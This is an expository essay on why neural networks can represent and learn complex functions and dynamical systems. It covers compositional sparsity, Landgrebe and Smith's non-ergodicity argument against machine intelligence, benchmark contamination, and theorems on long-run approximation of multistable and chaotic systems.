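Most of the saving comes early. With k hidden layers, Rolnick and Tegmark give an upper bound on the number of neurons that grows like

d^((k−1)/k) · 2^(d^(1/k)).

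For 20 inputs, this gives about 100 neurons with two hidden layers and about 50 with three, ignoring constant factors. They also trained networks of many widths and depths to multiply 20 numbers between 0 and 2. The width needed for training to succeed fell with depth much as the formula predicts, so in this case training did find the smaller networks.

Poggio and Liao (2018), in *Theory I*, extend the idea from products to any function built from small parts. Their example has eight inputs:

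f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

Each of the seven h functions takes only two inputs. A deep network can approximate each one separately and connect the approximations in the same pattern. Errors at the bottom pass upwards, but if the h functions change gradually, the total error stays within a fixed multiple of the error in each approximation.

Recall that approximating a general function of d inputs with s bounded derivatives takes about ε^(−d/s) neurons. With d = 8, s = 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 0.1⁻⁴ = 10,000. The deep network needs seven pieces, each costing as much as a function of two inputs, so about 7 × 0.1⁻¹ = 70. The gap widens quickly with the number of inputs:

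| Inputs d | One hidden layer, general function | Deep network, function built from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 16 | 100 million | 150 |
| 64 | 10³² | 630 |

These figures leave out constants, which could change the row for eight inputs a good deal but could hardly matter in the row for 64. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the middle column gives the network size proven necessary for the hardest smooth functions of d inputs, and a function built from pairs might be easier even for a network with one hidden layer. The exponential gap is proven for at least one such function, the product of many numbers.

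*Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017), a review of these results, emphasises that shallow and deep networks are both universal. It also explains that the exponential saving of convolutional networks comes from their small filters and does not require applying the same filter everywhere. The network's wiring does not have to match the function exactly, as long as it contains the function's pattern of connections.

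### Easy to compute, hard to learn

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) make this explanation much broader in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*. They call a function compositionally sparse if one can build it from a reasonable number of parts, each with only a few inputs. "Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some power of the function's number of inputs. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in a reasonable time has this property, because the calculation breaks down into elementary logical operations with one or two inputs each. A deep network of reasonable size can therefore approximate any such function.

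Many problems have compositional sparsity, so the property is too common to explain very much by itself. A modern cipher, for example, is compositionally sparse. Given the key, a computer encrypts a message in a fraction of a second, and a deep network of moderate size could do the same. Yet a cipher is designed so that nobody can work it out from examples of messages and their encrypted versions. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Goldreich and colleagues that makes this precise. If certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold, some functions that computers can calculate quickly cannot be learned from examples in a reasonable time by a learner of any design.

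So the world has to supply more than functions with small parts, and Danhofer and colleagues suggest that it often supplies the intermediate results too. Suppose a learner must tell whether a list of 20 random bits contains an odd number of ones. Any 19 of the bits give no hint of the answer, so a learner that sees only lists and final answers has no partial progress to build on. If the examples also include the running answer after each bit, each step depends only on the previous running answer and the next bit, which gives four cases. Written language contains many explanations, calculations and proofs with their steps spelled out, which may partly explain why models trained on text learn to reason. Danhofer and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and they list as open questions how much help of this kind learning needs and whether gradient descent can find the parts of a function unaided.

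A rival account of the world's structure holds that real data have far fewer dimensions than they appear to have. A video of a swinging pendulum may contain 196,608 numbers per frame, but the angle alone determines the whole frame, so the frames lie along one curve. A learner that finds this curve avoids the curse of dimensionality. Real data often fit this account less neatly, and no known practical method is sure to find the curve or surface. The two accounts may well both be partly right.

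### Where the two views differ

Defenders of generality can draw a good reply from Wilson's own argument. A learner with a soft preference can only choose among the functions that its family contains. Suppose that after the three measurements at −1, 0 and 1, a fourth gives 8 at x = 2. The cubic family now has one member that fits, x³, and the penalty does not stop the learner from choosing it. No straight line fits all four points, and more measurements can't change that. Similarly, when Mingard and colleagues set their ceiling below the complexity of the target, the learners typically failed even on the training data.

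Hard constraints can also hurt performance when they are only nearly right. Wilson describes models with a soft preference for rotational symmetry that did as well on molecules as models with the symmetry built in. When the data had only approximate symmetry or none, the soft version did much better.

This reply establishes that wide reach requires a broad family, but not a universal one. Danhofer and colleagues' result covers every function a computer can calculate in a reasonable time, and it is hard to think of a practical task that needs more. The universal approximation theorems cover all continuous functions, but the vast majority of these may never come up in practice.

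Both sides can therefore agree that a model needs a broad family of functions and a bias that suits its data. They disagree about where the bias comes from and how much it varies between designs. If data and scale can supply a suitable bias, general designs should be nearly interchangeable. If the bias comes mainly from the design, two equally general networks can fit the same data perfectly and still give very different answers where there are no data.

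Improvement with scale doesn't settle whether generality explains the reach of neural networks. Wilson reports that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple functions, so making a network bigger changes its bias as well as its capacity. He also mentions a finding that favours the generality view. Image transformers aren't designed to respond in the same way to an object wherever it appears in an image, but after training they can do this even better than convolutional networks, which are designed to do it.

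The two views disagree most clearly about cases that more of the same data cannot resolve. When the double well is measured only from beads that started above 0, x − x³ and a rule with its left-hand valley at −0.5 fit equally well. Generality gives no reason to expect a network to learn one rather than the other. A bias towards simplicity favours x − x³, because a single formula covers both sides. But networks may have other biases that favour the wrong rule. Recurrent networks, for instance, tend towards a single attractor, so one could fit every measurement and have no left-hand valley at all.

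## The view that complex systems stay out of reach

People who credit generality and people who credit a bias towards simplicity disagree about how networks find good models, but both assume that good models exist. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, deny this for a large part of the world. In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and again in October 2026, they argue that no computer will ever match general human intelligence, because nobody can adequately model the systems that produce it. In their view, faster computers would not help, since a computer can only run the models it has. In a review of the book, Saba (2022) called their argument "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

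Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features the book attributes to complex systems. Their parts change over time, different parts interact in different ways, several physical forces act at once, an outside source of energy keeps them from reaching equilibrium, their boundary with the environment shifts, they are chaotic, and they are not ergodic.

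Chaos alone does not rule out a model, since the Lorenz system is chaotic and three short equations define it. The argument's main formal premise is that complex systems are not ergodic.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A system whose distribution of states stays the same over time is ergodic if every set of states that trajectories neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that, for an ergodic system, the long-run average of a quantity along almost any trajectory equals its average over the whole distribution.

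The double well is not ergodic. If half of a large number of beads start at −1 and the other half at +1, the distribution never changes, and the average position is 0. But each bead stays where it is, so its average over time is −1 or +1, and watching it forever would reveal nothing about the other valley.

Landgrebe and Smith take their main example from the physicist Ole Peters, who discusses the gap between the two kinds of average in *The ergodicity problem in economics*. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 percent a round. However, a player who wins as often as they lose loses about 5 percent a round, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting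 wealth. Their average is 1.1025, but three of the four are losses.

Collins, in *Ergodicity economics*, starts the player with $100 and tosses the coin 100 times. Average final wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses ends with 52 cents. Only about 14 percent of players finish with more than they started with. About one player in 62,000 wins at least 71 times, and these players hold more than half of all the money.

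### From non-ergodic systems to unreliable learning

People can estimate a trained model's future error from its error on test cases if the training, test and future cases all come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic process breaks this condition because its future contains cases outside the training distribution, so a small test error doesn't guarantee a small error later. They hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are both non-ergodic, so no dataset can sample them adequately. In a passage from their book quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), they describe data from "a constantly changing, evasive distribution".

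Landgrebe and Smith accept the universal approximation theorems but see three limits on what these prove. The theorems show that good weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. They cover fixed functions on compact domains, whereas the domains of natural systems are open and shifting. They also assume a stable target mapping, and Landgrebe and Smith think non-ergodicity calls this assumption into question.

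The papers that prove the theorems concede the objection about training. The objection about compact domains also has some force, because a system's state can leave the set K. The objection about stable targets is weaker. The theorems need a stable rule, but the states that the rule produces need not settle. For example, the double well is non-ergodic, and the eight-neuron network N₈ reproduces both of its valleys.

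### A non-ergodic system with a complete model

The gamble shows the same weakness. It is non-ergodic, but one line describes it completely, and that line is enough to calculate how the typical player will do.

A learner could even recover the rule from one player's history. The multipliers 1.5 and 0.6 are visible after a few rounds, and 1,000 rounds are usually enough to estimate the chance of winning to within about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the typical player loses. The logarithm of wealth is easier to work with, since each round adds 0.405 to it or subtracts 0.511. The average change is −0.053 a round, and nearly every player's own average approaches this value.

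Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then the obstacle to learning would have to be a lack of recurring patterns rather than non-ergodicity, and they would need to show separately that minds and societies have too few of these patterns.

Non-ergodicity also differs from a changing distribution. The beads in the double well have the same distribution forever. A learner who follows a bead in the right-hand valley has only seen that valley, but if the bead never leaves, the learner's predictions about it can still be good. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) turns this observation into a theorem. For certain mixtures of ergodic processes, guarantees about learning still hold, because the learner only has to predict the process it is "stuck" in. This does not extend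 to every case. According to *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014), there are processes with unchanging statistics for which a learner cannot identify the ergodic component that produced the data, though a weaker kind of learning is always possible. (Predicting the left-hand valley from data on the right is a harder problem, for which there are separate theorems.)

When the distribution changes, the usual guarantee weakens, but the model may still be accurate. Suppose a model errs on 0.1 percent of test cases, and no kind of case later becomes more than ten times as common. Its error rate can then rise to at most 1 percent. If new kinds of case appear, there is no such bound, and the result depends on what the model has learned. For example, if all the measurements of the double well come from above 0, no guarantee covers the left-hand valley, but a network that had learned x − x³ would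 still be correct there.

### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

Another argument for generality comes from physics and does not depend on neural networks. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed that an idealised computer can calculate any function that a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended this idea to nature, proposing that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Deutsch showed that ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he proposed a universal quantum computer that could.

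If the principle is true, nothing fundamental seems to rule out machine intelligence. The brain is a finite physical system that obeys quantum mechanics, so a quantum computer could simulate it to any desired precision.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, they argue that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that physics has only very incomplete models of nature outside idealised settings. Second, they argue that a simulation needs the brain's exact equations and starting state, which nobody can obtain. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. An instrument that recorded a billion particles a second would need about three billion years to record them all. Third, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system,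 and so would not predict an open environment.

The point about equations and starting states is strong. It rules out building a mind by copying a particular brain particle by particle, and it explains why the principle gives defenders of generality so little practical help. However, the makers of a language model train it on what people have written instead of starting from particles, so the question is how much of intelligence can be learned from that writing. The point about a single trajectory is much weaker, because a real brain also follows only one trajectory and cannot predict its environment. A simulation that acted as sensibly as the original brain would already be intelligent.

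Rapaport objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith never prove the mathematical impossibility they assert. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey the known methods and find them all inadequate. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, adding, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport replies that early humans could not have imagined calculus either.

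### How much of a system a model needs

Rapaport argues that every model leaves things out, and that people also act on partial models of the world. In an example he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a balloonist does not need to know what each atom of gas in the balloon is doing. An atomic description contains more information, but most of it would get in the way. The relevant standard for a self-driving car is whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but Landgrebe and Smith ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof.

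They have replied that they never demanded perfection, and that nobody can model even roughly how a foraging parrot masters a new situation.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon grants that some complex systems cannot be modelled adequately and asks what follows for intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith stress that people cope with such systems. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model, then people do not cope, because they cannot say whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now. If it means getting by without knowing, for example by packing both an umbrella and suntan lotion, then a computer with rough models and rules of thumb might cope too.

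Simon also distinguishes copying one particular system from producing another of the same type. No model can predict more than a few hours ahead which houses a given hurricane will hit, but a simulation can still produce a storm that behaves like hurricanes in general. Similarly, a computer model might be unable to predict what a particular person will decide and still reach human-level intelligence.

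Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's partial emulation of a mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. The comparison is fair, but forecasts are useful even though they are partial. Partial models would not be enough if intelligence required reproducing the brain's whole behaviour. As evidence that it does, Landgrebe and Smith argue that partial disturbances of the brain, such as intoxication, impair intelligence. But damage to one part can impair a system without every part being necessary. A flat tyre stops a car, for example, even though the car doesn't need its radio to drive.

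They also believe that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If so, a non-ergodic environment cannot by itself make intelligence impossible. They must therefore show that brains can do something computers cannot, and their case for that rests on the claim that nobody can model a complex system well enough. Simon doubts that computers lack the relevant features. He points out that gradient descent, for example, is non-ergodic, because training can get stuck in one region of the possible weights.

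### Contaminated benchmarks and new results

The other half of Landgrebe and Smith's October essay concerns the benchmark scores that companies often cite as proof of general ability. If a model's training data contains the questions and answers, a high score may only reflect memory. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. Leading models scored above 70 percent on Verified, but when SWE-bench Pro came out, with private code included, they scored only about 23 percent on it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems were also longer and harder.

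OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. The audit is therefore evidence that the benchmark was unreliable, but not that it always overstated the models' ability.

Contamination cannot explain a correct answer that nobody had before, because the answer could not have been in the training data. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released such an answer, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks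 every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers accepted it.

The result also bears on Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, the prediction is false, and not just because of this proof. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so almost every long question is new to a model, yet models can answer many such questions. The prediction is plausible only if it concerns new kinds of situation.

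Mathematics is poor evidence about complex systems, because its rules are fixed and a proof is right or wrong regardless of what happens in the world. Landgrebe and Smith could accept the Riemann proof and still hold that minds and societies are out of reach. The proteins that GPT-6.2 helped design are slightly better evidence, since some worked in the laboratory, but protein binding is a small and fairly stable part of what happens in a living body.

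### Systems that gain new parts

Landgrebe and Smith's case is strongest for systems whose list of state variables changes. The double well always has one variable and the Lorenz system always has three, but a model of shopping fitted to records from 1985 has no variable for online sales, and no amount of data from that year would supply one. Letting the rule depend on time does not solve this problem, because the modeler would need to know in advance how the rule will change. The approximation theorems do not solve it either, because they take the variables as given.

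Language avoids part of the difficulty. A language model has a fixed list of tokens, but people can use those tokens to describe things that did not exist when the list was made. The model can therefore process text about a new invention without any change to its design. Whether it then predicts the invention's consequences well is an empirical question, and people often predict them badly too.

To find out whether complex systems stay out of reach, Landgrebe and Smith reasonably propose to keep testing models on data from non-ergodic processes that was not available in training. They expect such tests to expose the limits of machines, but concede that models already achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests that resist contamination.

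## Whether an approximation holds in the long run

Funahashi and Nakamura's theorem covers only runs of a fixed length T, so it places no limit on a network's error after T. Its error bound also grows exponentially with T and therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy over an unlimited run.

Suppose the true rule is x' = 0, so the state never changes, and a network's rule is x' = 0.0001. The network stays within 0.01 of the true state for 100 units of time, but it is off by 1 after 10,000 units, and the error keeps growing. With a more accurate network, the error would grow more slowly but still without limit.

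Newer theorems also often guarantee an approximation only over finite stretches of time. *Layered Dissipative Neural Fields* (2026), for example, proves universality for a model with infinitely many neurons, but its guarantee that the model can imitate other dynamical systems has this limit.

### Systems that forget

An approximation's error can stay small forever if the system shrinks old errors as fast as the network adds new ones. For example, in the system x' = −x + u, where u is an input, the gap between two trajectories with the same input shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. If a network's estimate of x' is off by at most δ, this adds to the gap between the network's state and the true state at a rate of at most δ, while the system shrinks the gap at a rate equal to the gap's size. A gap that starts at zero therefore never exceeds δ.

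Hanson and Raginsky (2020) proved in *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets* that, for any tolerance, a single recurrent network can approximate a stable system to within that tolerance at all times. Stable here means that trajectories from different starting points approach each other whenever they receive the same input.

*Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps and Dynamical Systems by Neural Network Architectures*, a master's thesis by Hanson (2020), gives the full proof, which adds up what remains of every past error. If a displacement of size h shrinks to at most c·h·e^(−κt) after time t, a rate error of at most δ causes a total error of at most cδ/κ. Slower decay is also enough, provided that the total stays finite. For vector fields in Barron's class, the number of neurons needed grows at most like (b/ε)², where b is the total remaining effect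 of a unit error (here c/κ) and ε is the tolerance. If displacements shrink ten times as slowly, the network may therefore need a hundred times as many neurons, but that number does not depend on the length of the run.

*Echo state networks are universal* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2018) proves that echo state networks, a common kind of reservoir computer, can approximate any discrete-time system with fading memory, and that the approximation holds over an unlimited time as long as the inputs stay within fixed bounds. A system has fading memory if inputs that agree in the recent past lead to nearly the same output, however much they differed long ago. The temperature of a house is an example, because last year's heating has no noticeable effect on it today. The theorem allows the network's connections to depend on the system being approximated, so it does not show that random connections are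 good enough.

A system can stop depending on its starting point without ever settling into a fixed state. In *Universal Time-Uniform Trajectory Approximation for Random Dynamical Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bishop (2022) studied systems that apply a randomly chosen rule at each step, and required only that, on average, they shrink the gap between two copies that receive the same random choices. In one example, a coin toss decides whether the system stretches horizontal distances by a factor of 10/9 and halves vertical ones, or does the reverse. A single step can widen a gap by 11 percent, but after two steps the average gap is at most 0.9 times its original size, because shrinking often offsets the stretching in each direction. Another example, Barnsley's fern, keeps jumping among points that form the shape of a fern leaf, yet two copies that start in different places and receive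 the same random choices converge.

These guarantees exclude systems with long memories. In the rule x → 0.9x + u, with inputs between −1 and 1, everything older than the last hundred inputs changes the state by less than 0.0003. A feedforward network that receives the last hundred inputs could therefore replace a recurrent one. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, proved this for stable recurrent networks in general. They also found that stable networks often did as well as unstable ones on standard sequence tasks, so a short memory may be enough for many applications.

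In the double well, a bead pushed over the hill will still be in the other valley a year later, so the effect of the push does not fade. A theorem that requires fading memory therefore excludes all multistable systems. Such a theorem also does little to distinguish neural networks from simpler models. Ságodi and Park note in their survey of earlier results that linear systems with a polynomial output can already approximate every fading-memory system.

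### Close for ever, from nearly every start

Multistable systems need a different standard of success, because a network that misplaces the hilltop of the double well even slightly will predict the wrong valley for any bead that starts between the true hilltop and the network's.

Ságodi and Park allow for a few such failures. They call two systems ε-δ close if the fraction of starting points from which their trajectories ever differ by more than ε is less than δ.

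Suppose a network gets the double well right apart from a constant error ν = 0.01:

x' = x − x³ + 0.01.

Near each valley the slope of x − x³ is −2, so the valley moves by about ν/2, from 1 to 1.005 and from −1 to −0.995. The hilltop moves from 0 to about −0.01. A bead that starts between −0.01 and 0 should roll to the left, but the network sends it to the right. These starting points make up 0.01/4, or 0.25 percent, of the interval from −2 to 2.

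The fraction δ must be larger than this if ε is small. A bead that starts at 0.02 reaches the correct valley in both systems, but the network's bead leaves the hilltop earlier and is far ahead for a while. For ε = 0.1, about 2 percent of starts fail the test at some point.

In the long run only the final positions matter. The misdirected beads end up about 2 units from where they should be, and all the others are off by about 0.005. The mean squared error is about 0.01, and more than 99 percent of it comes from the 0.25 percent of beads in the wrong valley. Ságodi and Park prove that ε-δ closeness keeps the long-run mean squared error below ε² + δD², where D is the largest distance between two states. The converse is false, so a model with a low average error may still have the wrong attractors.

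### Which systems the theorem covers

Ságodi and Park prove that for every system in a large class, the Morse–Smale systems, and any positive ε and δ, some finite neural ODE is ε-δ close to that system. A Morse–Smale system has finitely many resting states and repeating cycles, and every trajectory approaches one of them. Each of these must be hyperbolic, which for a resting state means that small displacements grow or shrink exponentially in every direction. A further condition excludes connections that a small change to the system would break, such as a trajectory that runs exactly from one saddle point to another.

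The double well qualifies, but x' = −x³ does not. Its only resting state is 0, where the slope of −x³ is zero, so small displacements shrink much more slowly than exponentially. Adding a constant error of 0.01 moves this resting state to about 0.215, more than forty times as far as the same error moves the valleys of the double well.

For systems that always come to rest, the proof has three steps.

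The network has to match the slopes of the vector field as well as its values. Suppose a network adds the ripple 0.001·sin(10,000(x − 1)) to x − x³. Its values are never off by more than 0.001, but at x = 1 the ripple has a slope of 10, which outweighs the true slope of −2. The stable resting state at x = 1 therefore becomes unstable, and a new stable one appears very close to it on each side. Smooth neural networks can approximate slopes and values together, and a theorem by Jacob Palis and Stephen Smale then guarantees that a good enough network has the same arrangement of resting states and connecting trajectories as the true system.

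The next step limits how many starting points the network puts in the wrong basin. The boundary between two basins is a single point in the double well and typically a curve in the plane, so it takes up no volume. The network's boundary lies close to the true one, and the misplaced starting points lie in the strip between them. Improving the network makes this strip as thin as required.

For starting points outside that strip, the proof combines two bounds. Every such trajectory gets near an attractor within some fixed time, and until then the exponential bound on the error is enough. After that, the attractor pulls in both the true and approximate trajectories, and old errors fade, as in a forgetful system. The error stays below a constant times ν/λ for all time, where ν is the network's error and λ is the slowest rate at which displacements shrink near an attractor. For the valleys of the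 double well, λ is 2, which is why they moved by ν/2.

The result removes an important limit, because a multistable system needs to remember only which basin it is in. However, polynomials would also work, as with the finite-time theorem, because the proof relies only on approximating values and slopes. The proof also assumes that the vector field points inwards everywhere on the region's boundary, so that no trajectory escapes, and it does not cover systems with changing inputs.

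### Clocks that drift

When a system settles into a cycle, a network may reproduce the shape of the cycle almost perfectly but go round it at slightly the wrong speed. If its period is wrong by 0.1 percent, it is half a cycle out after 500 cycles. Its error is then as large as the cycle itself, and making the period more accurate only delays this.

Ságodi and Park solve this by matching the true period exactly. Multiplying a vector field by a constant changes the speed along every trajectory but not its path. If the network's cycle takes 10.01 units of time and the true one takes 10, multiplying the network's vector field by 1.001 removes the mismatch. Any gap that arose while the trajectory approached the cycle then stays the same size instead of growing.

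With several cycles, each may need a different correction. The proof corrects the speed near each cycle separately, using functions that equal 1 on that cycle and almost 0 on the others. The corrections interfere slightly, but if the interference is weak enough, some combination of them gets every period right.

Ságodi and Park doubt that ordinary training can match the period exactly. The correction requires measuring the error in the period and cancelling it exactly, whereas gradient descent only makes errors smaller. Networks with exactly the right period are also infinitely rare among all possible networks, and almost any small change to the weights spoils the match. Ságodi and Park suggest building the period into the model as a separate adjustable number. For many purposes, though, it is unreasonable to demand exact timing. A model of a heartbeat, for example, can be useful without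 predicting the exact second of the millionth beat.

### A line that breaks into points

Some systems have a continuous line of resting states. For example, the rule x' = 0, y' = −y moves every state in the plane toward the horizontal axis, where every point is a resting state. Such systems can store any number as a position along the line, and neuroscientists use them to model short-term memory.

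Almost any error destroys the line of resting states. A constant error in x' makes the stored number drift forever. An error that changes sign along the line leaves resting states only at the points where it is zero. The state then drifts to one of the stable ones, so the system can store only separate values instead of a continuous range.

The proof uses this by placing the notches close together. For example, the rule x' = −0.001·sin(100πx) has stable resting states at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, with unstable ones halfway between. A stored number slides to the nearest stable state, at most 0.01 away, and stays there. With enough notches, the error stays as small as desired indefinitely.

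The method also works for a continuous family of cycles if they all have the same period. The network then has finitely many cycles, and a trajectory settles on one close to the true cycle. If the periods varied across the family, the network's cycle and the true one would slowly drift out of step, and no choice of finitely many cycles would prevent it.

### What to ask of a chaotic system

Ságodi and Park leave out chaotic systems because ε-δ closeness is the wrong goal for such systems. Even a prediction from the exact equations does not stay close if the measured starting state is slightly off. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) puts the limit for any prediction of a chaotic system at a few Lyapunov times.

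A model's long-run behavior is better judged by whether its state spends the right share of its time in each region. A distribution of states is invariant if applying the rule to a state drawn at random from it gives a state with the same distribution (*Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics*, 2026). The chaotic rule that turns x into 4x(1 − x) has such a distribution between 0 and 1. From almost every start, the state spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. Two runs can be in different states at step 1,000 and still have nearly the same shares.

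*Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) aims to preserve the long-run statistics instead of matching trajectories. But statistics alone are too weak a test, because drawing states at random from a long record of the Lorenz system would reproduce its distribution without modeling how one state leads to the next.

Researchers therefore also compare the shape of the attractor and the rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge. *Two-shot learning of multiple strange attractors* (2026) scores a model by its relative errors in the largest Lyapunov exponent and the correlation dimension. The correlation dimension describes how fast the number of pairs of states within a given distance of each other grows as that distance increases. It is 1 for a curve, 2 for a surface and about 2.05 for the Lorenz attractor. The paper separately measures how long a forecast stays accurate, because a model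 can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Accurate steps, wrong statistics

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) found, in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, that a model that gets each step nearly right often gets the statistics wrong. They trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points from a Lorenz trajectory, each paired with the state 0.01 time units later. On 8,000 test points, the best-known example had an average error of less than 5 percent in the vector field. Yet when it ran on its own, it produced a trajectory unlike almost any of the true system's, with a very different distribution of states.

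The Lorenz system has three Lyapunov exponents, about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The negative one describes how fast trajectories fall onto the attractor. The neural ODE's positive exponent was roughly right, but its negative one was wrong.

Park and colleagues then changed the training loss to penalise errors in the slopes of the one-step map as well as its values. They compared the two losses on an ordinary feedforward network, a residual network and a Fourier neural operator, which processes its input partly as a sum of waves.

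| Design | Trained on | Distance between distributions | Error in Lyapunov exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | values | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Feedforward | values and slopes | 0.68 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| Residual | values | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | values and slopes | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| Fourier | values | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| Fourier | values and slopes | 1.31 | 0.051 | 0.97 |

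The third column gives roughly the average distance each state would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the true one. The Lorenz attractor is only about 50 units tall, so 18.97 is a very large error. Training on slopes reduced the error in the exponents by a factor of at least 400 for every design. When trained on values alone, the residual network matched the true distribution far better than the other two designs did, but its exponents were just as wrong.

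The data lie on a thin attractor and contain little information about what happens on either side of it. This cannot fully explain the failure, which persisted when Park and colleagues added data from trajectories still approaching the attractor.

Their theoretical explanation rests on shadowing. In certain idealised chaotic systems, if a model is close to the true rule in both values and slopes, then a true trajectory from a slightly different starting point stays close to the model's trajectory forever. The model's long-run prediction is therefore wrong for the actual starting point but close to a trajectory the system could follow. Closeness in values alone does not guarantee this.

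A trajectory can be possible for a system but unrepresentative of it. Under the rule 4x(1 − x), a state that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there forever, so its statistics don't describe the system. Park and colleagues therefore have to assume that the shadowing trajectories are typical. In a modified version of the tent map, a simple chaotic rule, they usually are not, and the networks learned the slopes well but still had the wrong statistics and Lyapunov exponents.

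Training on slopes also helped with a much larger system. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular patterns such as those in flame fronts, has 127 variables once space is divided into a grid. The best model trained on slopes got more than half of the first 64 exponents right to within 10 percent, while the best model trained on values got two of them right. But 127 variables give 16,129 slopes at each point, and researchers would have to estimate these for a real system because measurements don't include them.

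### Training for the long run

Since then, several groups have put long-run behaviour directly into the training loss. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) divides the state space into cells and compares the model's long-run distribution over these cells with that of the data. Unlike a loss that matches every point, this comparison does not heavily penalise a model that reproduces the motion correctly but runs ahead of or behind a particular trajectory. *Conditional Quantum Priors for Chaotic Fluid Dynamics* describes a model that learns how the statistics depend on a parameter of the system. Its output can serve as a training target at other parameter values without retraining.

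Alternatives to ordinary training matter more when the data are noisy. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) started 5,000 states on the true attractor and compared their evolution under the true equations with their evolution under neural ODEs trained on noisy data. The difference between the two sets of states was zero at first, rose as the trajectories separated, and then levelled off at a value that measured the error in the model's long-run distribution. Ordinary training gave worse distributions as the noise increased. Two alternatives were much less sensitive to noise. One used information about neighbouring states, and the other, DySLIM, penalised a mismatch in long-run statistics. They did about equally well on short forecasts, but DySLIM was slightly better in the long run.

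*Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) is about finding out why a long forecast went wrong. It separates the new error a network makes at each step from the growth or shrinkage of its earlier errors. Two models with the same one-step error can have very different long-run errors if one model's errors are in directions that the system shrinks.

*Physics is the Best Teacher* tests models over 50 Lyapunov times from 500 starting states, discards the first five Lyapunov times and compares 450,000 of the model's states with the same number of true states. This kind of test can reveal a badly wrong distribution of states even if every short forecast looks good. However, a model could still pass if it lacked an attractor that no test trajectory reached.

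## Whether a system that can be represented can be learned from data

If every recorded trajectory leads to the same attractor, a model can fit all the recordings and still lack the system's other attractors. To define learnability with this problem in mind, Göring and colleagues divide the state space into basins of attraction, some of which the data cover. They call a system strictly learnable, for a given family of models and a given dataset, if every model in the family with zero error on the observed basins also has zero error on the unobserved ones.

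Because the system may be chaotic, a model can be judged by its long-run behaviour, meaning the time it spends in each region and the positions and Lyapunov exponents of its attractors. A model that misses an attractor provably has an error proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. For example, a model of the double well that lacks the left-hand valley is wrong for half of all starting states.

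### Fitting a list of known terms

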